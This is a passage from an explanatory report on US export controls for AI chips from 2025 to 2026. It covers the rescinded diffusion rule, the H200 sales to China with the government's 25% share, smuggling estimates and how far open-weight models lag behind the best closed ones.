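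The rule would have loosened controls on some countries. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, who had needed a licence for any advanced chip since 2023, could have placed small orders without one. CSIS thought the United Arab Emirates was well placed to get approved status for its companies.

In Europe the dispute was also about the single market. A German company could not have passed chips on to a Polish one without American permission, although goods normally move freely between the two countries. Two European commissioners objected that the framework treated member states differently, and argued that selling chips to the whole EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

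CSIS's main worry was how the middle group would respond over time. It expected some governments to seek promotion to the trusted group, and others to help build less advanced AI technologies that did not depend on Washington. It also thought the exemption for published weights would push middle-group developers towards open models, where Chinese companies such as DeepSeek were strong. Few of these countries were likely to build leading models anyway, but CSIS saw a big difference between predicting that a country would fail and telling it "you are not allowed to try".

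### Control or diffusion

A month before the rule came out, Winter-Levy had described the opposing camps for the Carnegie Endowment, drawing on dozens of interviews with officials, companies and researchers. Supporters of a strategy of control wanted advanced chips and weights to stay within a small club of allies. Supporters of a strategy of diffusion wanted American AI to spread abroad as fast as possible. (In this debate the word "diffusion" names a policy, while the 2025 rule uses it for the process that officials wanted to manage.)

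Supporters of the controls relied heavily on a 2024 memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected AI to transform science and military power within a few years. If he is right, data centres in countries such as Saudi Arabia are a security risk. The host government could steal model weights, as Saudi agents stole information from inside Twitter in 2014 and 2015, or seize the building, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. The 2025 rule required security measures against theft. It could not prevent a seizure, but a government that took over an approved American company's data centres would have gained at most 7% of that company's computing power.

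Supporters of the controls also argued that more countries with leading AI would mean more competitors, each with a reason to cut corners on safety. Opponents replied that countries left out, such as India and the United Arab Emirates, might abandon international work on AI safety, which they had only tentatively joined.

Diffusion supporters feared that customers who were refused would turn to China. Saudi Arabia, which had faced restrictions on American chips, had increased its joint ventures with Chinese companies and invested $400 million in Zhipu AI, a Chinese startup. Supporters of controls replied that China was itself short of advanced chips, and CSIS also judged Huawei to be one or two generations behind Nvidia. This argument is good for training models but weaker for running finished ones, which may need fewer of the best chips. China might offer a government a local data centre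 to run models, while American companies offered only a service over the internet.

The diffusion camp valued speed because customers rarely change cloud providers once they have built their software around one. Some supporters also argued that AI systems reflect the values of the country that makes them, and wanted American systems in use before Chinese ones. The rule partly addressed this concern by not restricting hosted access, so customers anywhere could use American models while the weights stayed under American control.

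Much of the disagreement comes from different forecasts. If AI brings a sudden jump in power within a few years, even a short delay for rivals may be worth a lot of lost trade and goodwill. If it spreads through the economy over decades, as many diffusion supporters expect, a short delay gains little, and the lost customers may never return. BIS left the question open, setting its caps only to 2027 and planning to review them every year after that.

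Winter-Levy also described a strategy of leverage, which uses access to American AI to win concessions from other governments. The 2025 rule partly followed this strategy by letting a government double its country's cap in return for security assurances. Such offers give leverage only while buyers have no comparable supplier.

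## Case-by-case chip exports, May 2025 to May 2026

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the Framework and promised a replacement. A year later, it had not issued one. In the meantime, it handled the largest chip sales one at a time, through deals with foreign governments and licences for particular buyers.

BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the Framework would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, wanted American AI to reach "trusted foreign countries" and not adversaries. The Framework had the same aim, but Kessler published no list of trusted countries. Governments could no longer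 look up their rank, though they could hope to negotiate a better one.

American companies were pleased. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling a Senate committee that he preferred "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion", though with some guardrails. Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, asked for simple rules that would let allies use American technology while protecting it.

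BIS issued three guidance documents on the same day, according to a summary by the research firm Kharon. In one, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere probably broke American export rules, because the chips had probably been made for Huawei with American technology without permission. In another, it warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew a customer was using American chips to train or run Chinese models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The last listed 11 warning signs of smuggling, such as a residential delivery address, and seven checks for sellers to make. The guidance added no new licence requirement.

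### Gulf deals and American packages

Without the Framework, the department made deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It licensed Nvidia and Cerebras, another American chipmaker, to supply companies there, and both countries agreed to invest in the United States. According to *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* in Tom's Hardware, the licences reportedly required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent on infrastructure in the two countries.

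This was a version of the leverage strategy Winter-Levy had described, but the concession was largely money. Such a rule favours buyers with capital to spare. Malaysia, which had stood to lose the most under the Framework's caps, would have found it much harder to match its data-centre spending dollar for dollar than Abu Dhabi would.

In July 2025 President Trump also signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign customers, including chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications, and the government helps the chosen groups with financing and diplomacy. The order has officials choose which exports to promote, but it didn't change the rules on which to restrict or exempt anyone from licensing.

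### The H20 and the payment to the government

Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to fall just under the 2023 limits, which did not cover memory speed. In April 2025 the company told investors that the government now required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link speed. Officials gave this instruction to Nvidia directly and did not change the published limits. The company took a $5.5 billion charge (RTTNews, *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders*, 2026).

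In August the administration let sales resume on the unusual condition that Nvidia give the government 15% of its revenue from AI chips sold in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The payment did nothing to reduce any danger the H20 posed in the hands of the Chinese army, so the condition made sense only if officials had already decided that the danger was tolerable.

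Few Chinese companies bought Nvidia's H20 chip. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* (2025) puts H20 revenue at about $50 million of Nvidia's $57 billion total for the quarter reported in November 2025. Beijing had reportedly told state bodies to avoid Nvidia's products.

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the U.S. government would receive 25% of the sales. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, which is nearly seven times that of the H20, and its memory is faster than that of either chip.

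### The case for selling the second-best chip

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, had lobbied for months for such sales. He argued that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market in which to grow, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). If Chinese developers bought Nvidia's chips, they would keep writing software for them, and Huawei would have fewer customers to pay for its next design. Nvidia's best chips would be withheld, so Chinese buyers would depend on the company and stay behind. Kessler made a similar argument in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), saying that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Trump cited jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to ArentFox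 Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposed selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. In Congress, Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in January 2026 that private Chinese companies were helping China's military by buying American chips. The H200 was also less outdated than "second-best" suggests. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, counted 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters in December 2025 as running mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, according to Asianet Newsable.

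Huang's argument depends on how Beijing would respond if Washington allowed the sales. If China's government intended to protect Huawei's market anyway, American sales would not stop it, and the chips that got through would only add to China's computing power. Beijing's treatment of the H20 already suggested that it intended to do so.

### The ceiling of January 2026

BIS turned Trump's announcement into regulation on January 13, 2026, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect two days later. Until then, officials presumed that they would refuse a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Now they would consider applications case by case if a chip had

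- a TPP below 21,000, and
- a total memory bandwidth (the speed at which the chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Application for a buyer in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Refusal presumed |

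The rule kept the performance threshold above which chips need an export licence and added a second, higher threshold. Sales of chips between the two are possible, but sales of chips above the second are almost ruled out. Officials therefore still ranked chips by performance and restricted the fastest first, but they raised the point of near-certain refusal more than fourfold.

The 21,000 ceiling is just above the performance of AMD's MI325X. As in 2022, the products on sale explain the number better than any military calculation, and BIS again published no such calculation. BIS said it aimed to keep the recipient country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. This is close to the "sliding scale" that Sullivan rejected in 2022, except that the ceiling stays fixed unless officials raise it.

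Nvidia avoided the 2022 test by slowing only its chips' connections. Under the 2026 rule, a chip must stay below both ceilings to qualify, so lowering one figure doesn't make up for exceeding the other ceiling. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this excludes designs made solely for export, as the A800 and H800 were.

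BIS now limited memory speed, but it set the limit high enough to admit the chips that run finished models well. In the earlier example of a model with 70 gigabytes of weights, the H200's memory would let it produce about 69 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 48 for the H100 and 57 for the H20. The speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips had been one of the two criteria in the 2022 test. The exporter must still report that speed, but the rule sets no limit on it.

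### Conditions on each sale

A chip under both ceilings qualifies only for case-by-case review, and BIS may still deny the license. To get that review, the exporter must certify a long list of facts. Otherwise, BIS presumes denial.

For each chip model, the total computing power exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received since the model went on sale. If American customers have received a million H200s, Chinese buyers could receive up to 500,000. The allowance grows with American sales, so it stops growing when American customers move on to newer chips.

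**American supply.** The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States. It must also show that making the chips will not use factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users.

**Testing.** An independent laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chip's speed, memory and connections. The testing must take place in the United States, and the laboratory must have its headquarters there and no financial stake in the sale.

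**Customers.** The chips may not go to military or intelligence users, or be used for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. The Chinese buyer must describe how it screens its own customers and secures its building. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other countries. Prohibited users may not access the chips over the internet or use algorithms trained on them.

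These customer conditions again require exporters to distinguish civilian from military buyers, a distinction BIS had abandoned in 2022. The bureau did not explain why exporters could now make it. It expected about 100 more licence applications a year and estimated that the changes would add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total. Morgan Lewis, by contrast, advised exporters to track their American sales of each model, coordinate production plans with their manufacturers and investigate their customers' customers.

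The new review covers only chips shipped from the United States to users inside China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for chips sent from a third country or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China and Macau. ByteDance could therefore hope for a licence to put H200s in a data centre in China but not in Malaysia, where it rents much of its computing power.

### The 25% tariff

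The day after BIS released the rule, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) sets out the two groups of chips it covers:

| TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | MI325X |

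The tariff exempts chips imported for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, consumer products, industry and public bodies, so it falls mainly on chips that pass through the United States on their way to a foreign buyer. The export rule requires a test in the United States and excludes shipments from third countries, so Nvidia can't ship its H200s straight from Taiwan to China. Each chip has to enter the United States first, and the government then collects its 25%.

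This roundabout design may be meant to get around the Constitution's ban on export taxes, since a direct charge on sales to China looks much like one. An import tariff avoids that problem, but it also applies to chips bound for friendly countries if the seller brings them through the United States. The H100 is within both of the rule's ceilings, but the tariff does not cover it because its memory is slower.

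### How many chips China received

Exports under the licences began slowly. By March 2026 Nvidia had Chinese orders and had restarted production, but it had recorded no revenue from them. In May Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but that Nvidia had delivered nothing. On July 14 Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. Quaggin (2026) reported that the US called the exports "trivial", in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

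Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper chips to China then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, about 2% of its revenue. On November 17, the company announced that it was no longer shipping them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the figure covers all licensed Hopper products, not only the H200.

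Nobody has published a count of the chips. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. The $2.4 billion in revenue would equal 96,000 chips at $25,000 each, roughly the price of an H100 when the Framework came out. The true number depends on the price and on how much of the revenue came from other products, so tens of thousands is a safer estimate.

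The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong show how much the policy had changed. Their combined TPP is about 9.5 billion, twelve times what the Framework would have let a middle-group country such as India import under ordinary licences in three years. China's government kept most of the chips out. Mayer Brown had reported in January that Chinese officials were telling companies not to buy the H200 unless they needed it, and that customs had stopped clearing it.

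### American customers first

Some members of Congress preferred to rank the buyers. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act of 2025 would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American businesses before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. Export limits under such a rule would depend less on a chip's performance than on American demand for it. The rule would nearly stop exports to those countries when chips are scarce and barely restrict them when chips are plentiful.

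The bill did not require anyone to judge how dangerous a chip was, so its supporters could present it as a help to American start-ups as well as a security measure. But it would have done little for security when chips were plentiful, because China could have bought whatever American customers left over. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final text that December. Mayer Brown still listed the chip bill as pending in January 2026.

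BIS still adopted much of the idea in its conditions on American supply. But BIS can rewrite its own regulation, whereas only Congress could have repealed the act. Mast's AI Overwatch Act would have addressed this by giving Congress 30 days' notice before BIS licensed advanced chips for China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, as happens with major arms sales.

### A worldwide licence, drafted and withdrawn

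While BIS was easing sales to China, it was drafting a rule for the rest of the world. The Commerce Department sent the draft to other agencies in late February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would need US permission for virtually all AI chip exports. The draft dropped the Framework's tiers and the exception for trusted countries, and ranked buyers mainly by the size of their orders.

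Orders of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have received quick approval. Buyers of larger quantities would have had to seek clearance before applying, disclose their business and accept inspections by American officials. CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* describes a document under which foreign companies wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their own governments. For 200,000 or more, the draft might have required security guarantees or investment in American data centres, similar to the Gulf deals.

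These thresholds were generous. A thousand GB300s have a combined TPP of about 60 million, more than twice the Framework's yearly limit for small orders. Two hundred thousand have about 12 billion, more than twice what the Framework would have let an approved national company hold in one country in 2027. But the draft treated German and Indian buyers alike, so allies who had been free to import under the Framework would have been worse off. Matching investment would also have roughly doubled the cost of a very large project.

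The department withdrew the draft on March 13. An American official called it preliminary, and a former official thought the withdrawal reflected differing views inside the administration about how to lead the world in AI while protecting national security. Kessler had promised in May 2025 to sell as much American technology as possible, but the draft would have given the department's licensing office a say in nearly every sale. Business Standard's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* reports that approval would have depended partly on agreements between governments. The department tried to hold both positions, saying publicly that it was considering formalizing the Gulf approach but would never return to the "burdensome" Framework.

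In July Kessler told Congress that the Framework was not worth replacing at all, though he expected more rules on chips and AI.

### Was the Framework still law?

By then BIS had announced the Framework's withdrawal but had not carried it out. In one version of the May 2025 press release, the department had "announced" a rescission; in the other, it had "initiated" one. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, Congress's audit agency, whether the announcement was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect, and Congress can then vote it down.

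The Commerce Department argued that it had only begun to repeal the Framework and had told the public how it meant to use its enforcement discretion. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated May 12, agreed that the repeal was not final, so the Framework remained in the regulations. But GAO found that the decision not to enforce the Framework was final, because the department had not put it out for comment or described it as provisional. The non-enforcement decision applied to every exporter and set aside duties that the Framework imposed, such as the licence requirement for model weights. GAO concluded that it was a rule and that the department should have submitted it.

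Agencies often choose which offences to pursue, so GAO had to explain why the Commerce Department's decision not to enforce the Framework was different. It pointed to a year in which the Education Department held off penalties for missed student-loan payments. Borrowers still owed the money and interest still accrued, so their obligations hadn't changed. Commerce, by contrast, was acting as if the Framework no longer existed. It had also told GAO that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which GAO took as evidence that the decision affected outsiders' rights.

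GAO cannot force BIS to enforce anything, and Matt Rosenbaum and Manny Levitt of the law firm Holland & Knight expected little practical effect. Exporters still had reason to worry, because the government has five years to bring a case under the 2018 act, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted. A company that had relied on the press release would have a good defence, but by GAO's account the promise in it had never legally taken effect. BIS did not formally repeal the Framework until November 2026, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026).

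### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

The unfinished repeal also put an older control in doubt. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the buyer's office was. In the Framework, BIS moved this requirement for the most powerful chips into the section that created the worldwide licence (Crowell & Moring, 2026). After BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide licence, it was unclear whether it had also stopped enforcing the older requirement. If it had, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could buy chips that its parent could not.

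BIS answered more than a year later, on May 31, 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applied, because it was older than the Framework. "Until further notice", data-centre operators acting in good faith did not have to stop using chips they already had. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance also covered other products containing the chips.

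Rosenbaum and Levitt, in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), warned exporters not to treat the non-enforcement policy as blanket protection. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that favours stricter controls, argued in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that American firms might have sold "an untold number" of chips to Chinese subsidiaries through the gap, and pointed to a surge in orders from Southeast Asia.

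The guidance does not show that such sales took place, and a data-centre boom would raise orders from Southeast Asia with or without them. The gap was also narrower than FDD implied, at least from January 2026, when the H200 rule stated that BIS would by default refuse licences for sales to Chinese-owned buyers outside China. For the eight months before that, BIS had said nothing, and exporters had only the unenforced section to go by.

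Lawmakers objected most to the part about existing chips. At the July hearing, Republican Bill Huizenga asked Kessler why Chinese companies could keep Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, that they might have obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler replied that companies without a licence should report the violation themselves. FDD wanted the department to start revoking access to the chips and wanted Congress to find out how many there were.

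## What the chip controls had achieved and cost by 2026

Researchers can only estimate how many advanced chips Chinese companies can use. Chip makers often don't know who ends up with their chips after the first buyer, smugglers don't disclose their sales, and China publishes little about its data centres.

To add up different kinds of chip, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an Nvidia H100. The unit leaves out memory speed, so it understates how useful chips such as the H20 are for running trained models.

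### China's share of computing power

Epoch AI, a research institute, uses customs records and figures on Chinese chip production to estimate where the world's AI chips have gone. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including the chips China made itself, and about 18% in all other countries. Figures for China tend to be too low. Federal Reserve (2026) staff charted data on large clusters and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

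In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, tried to count all the chips Chinese companies use, grouped by how they got them. The count includes chips they rent abroad, which Epoch's 10% leaves out.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
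| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch counts worldwide. Without the rented chips, it falls to about 1.8 million, or 9%, close to Epoch's own figure. ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch, so this match is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

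A second ChinaTalk article also estimated about 2.8 million, working backwards from the computing power that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. A reader then pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 quadrillion operations per second at the end of 2025. If the official meant 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China. ChinaTalk is still confident only in the order of magnitude of its estimates.

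### Smuggled chips

In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers had brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. Its report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, models two routes. On one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries. On the other, smugglers run a real cloud company abroad, order large quantities from server makers and send some of the chips on to China. The model repeatedly drew values from a plausible range for each unknown, such as the number of front companies, and produced totals from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips.

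The researchers had some evidence for their ranges. Journalists had described single orders worth $120 million and $103 million, and Singapore had arrested three people over servers worth $390 million. The researchers also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though they called these data patchy and probably unreliable. At the median estimate, smuggling supplied about 10% of the training capacity that China acquired that year, but the range of 1% to 40% is too wide to support firm conclusions.

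Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for all smuggling through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of the computing power inside China. Epoch estimated the quantity from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half of that total comes from one American criminal case, in which prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors explicitly state only that $510 million worth reached China. The next largest case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and nobody has shown publicly where the rest went.

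Epoch then had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. Its median guess is 25%, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range is 10% to 80%. If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, a detection rate of 80% would imply that 250,000 were smuggled in total, and a rate of 10% would imply two million.

On the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the chips each one sells in a year, and allowed for chips that never pass through a dealer. This gave a median estimate of 700,000 chips, against 530,000 from the export side. But Epoch borrowed much of the dealer method from CNAS, and ChinaTalk used CNAS's figure for 2024, so the three estimates rest on some of the same guesses. The estimates are also sensitive to single cases, as when ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of the Supermicro charges.

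Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so importers there have less reason to hide them. At the price per unit of computing speed in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with smuggling but doesn't treat it as proof, because two countries' trade figures can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a port on their way elsewhere.

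Tighter limits also gave smugglers more customers. The Financial Times found that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of AI chips in China between April and July 2025, when the United States was blocking the H20. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips for 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents, three times its figure for 2024, partly because smugglers had moved to faster chips.

### Chips outside China

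Until BIS clarified the rule in May 2026, it was unclear whether sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad needed a licence. This uncertainty may have let through more chips than smuggling did, but the evidence is thin. An anonymous person in the chip supply chain told Reuters that the number was in the hundreds of thousands. This single figure has no method behind it and should count for little. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia 2026) also reports Nvidia's response that the guidance changed nothing for the company, because the Commerce Department had already told it by letter that such sales needed a licence. If Nvidia followed the letter, its own sales can't explain the figure, though sales by server makers and resellers might.

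Renting is probably the larger channel, and American rules mostly allowed it until November 2026. ChinaTalk reached its figure of about a million H100-equivalents by estimating ranges for known projects, above all a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and then applying a multiplier for unreported clusters. It asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would answer. Both this figure and the Reuters one could include chips in a Chinese subsidiary's data centre in Malaysia, so adding them could count some chips twice.

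ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use chips rented abroad for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader disputed this and seems right, since the heavy data traffic in training is between chips in the same building, and a developer in Beijing can start and monitor the work remotely. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

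### The lag of open-weight models

The most-watched measure of what computing power lets developers build is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. The best open-weight models of 2026 were mostly Chinese, so people often treat this lag as how far China is behind the United States.

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which that model would have matched the best model of any kind. The average gap was four months. Epoch counted an open model as a match if it won at least 5% of simulated comparisons, which is a generous test. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the gap grew to six months. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from five months earlier.

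In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers the hacking skills of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also ran it against a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. The simulated networks had no defenders, and AISI considers them weaker evidence than the short tasks.

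The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, got similar results on hacking and longer lags overall. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's general ability level with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. CAISI (2026) had earlier found that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind. In October, Epoch AI's newest measurement, in *Open-weight models*, put the hacking lag at six to seven months.

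| Measured by | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, best open model | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
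| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The shorter estimates of the gap in general ability are probably too short, partly because developers can tune models to well-known public tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares public with private tests, finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch also cannot score some of the strongest closed models, because companies hold them back.

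The lag is roughly the longest that a capability floor on models can delay access. If the United States had withheld Opus 4.6 from foreign users when it came out in February 2026, anyone could still have downloaded a model with about the same hacking skills by mid-June, and a three-month review would have taken up most of that time. After that, the capability is cheap. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

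### Why the lag is a poor measure of the chip controls

The length of the lag is not enough to judge whether the chip controls worked, because several other things also affect it.

The lag depends partly on which models companies choose to publish. On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which scores 141 on Epoch AI's index. Two days later it released the closed GPT-5, which scores 150. No export rule limited OpenAI's chips, and the company chose to keep the weights of its best model private. The same choice by other American companies would lengthen the lag whatever chips China had.

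Computing power also explains less of the lag than one might expect. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, and that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored 148, two points below GPT-5, with about an eleventh of the computing. Better methods account for part of the difference, but the two releases were less than six months apart. Over that time, the range of yearly improvement that Barnett cites implies that methods would have cut the computing needed by a factor of between 1.7 and about seven. Tuning to public tests and errors in Epoch's estimates may explain some of the rest. xAI's Grok 4 scored slightly below Kimi K2.5 with perhaps 86 times the computing, so spending more on chips does not reliably raise test scores either.

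Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is another route around the controls because it takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. DeepSeek released its R1 model a little over four months after OpenAI's o1, with about the same performance (Egan 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*). Many people believe that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's work, either through o1's answers or through conversations among engineers, but the public evidence doesn't show which. Chip limits do little to stop imitation because it depends on access to a model, though the imitator still needs chips to run the new model.

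The lag also reflects the chips that the controls let through, such as DeepSeek's H800s, and the help Chinese developers got from foreign models. Finding the effect of the controls would require knowing how far behind those developers would have been with free access to chips, and nobody has measured that.

### What American suppliers lost

In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group forecast, in *How Restricting Trade with China Could End US Semiconductor Leadership*, that a complete ban on chip sales to China would cost American chip companies 37% of their revenue and force severe cuts in research. The American chip industry's trade association commissioned the study. Later events are a poor test of the forecast, because the United States never imposed a complete ban and the AI boom brought chip makers customers the group had not foreseen.

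*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls with unaffected suppliers. The affected suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value in total, and their profits, bank loans and employment fell. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers whom the government had not targeted, and the study found no sign that they replaced lost customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries. Most of these controls named particular Chinese buyers, in many technologies, so the $130 billion is not the cost of the chip thresholds.

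By Epoch AI's count, Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion of H20s before the licence requirement of April 2025. Nvidia first estimated its charge from the requirement at $5.5 billion, then reported $4.5 billion. It also reported $2.5 billion of H20 orders that it could not ship that quarter.

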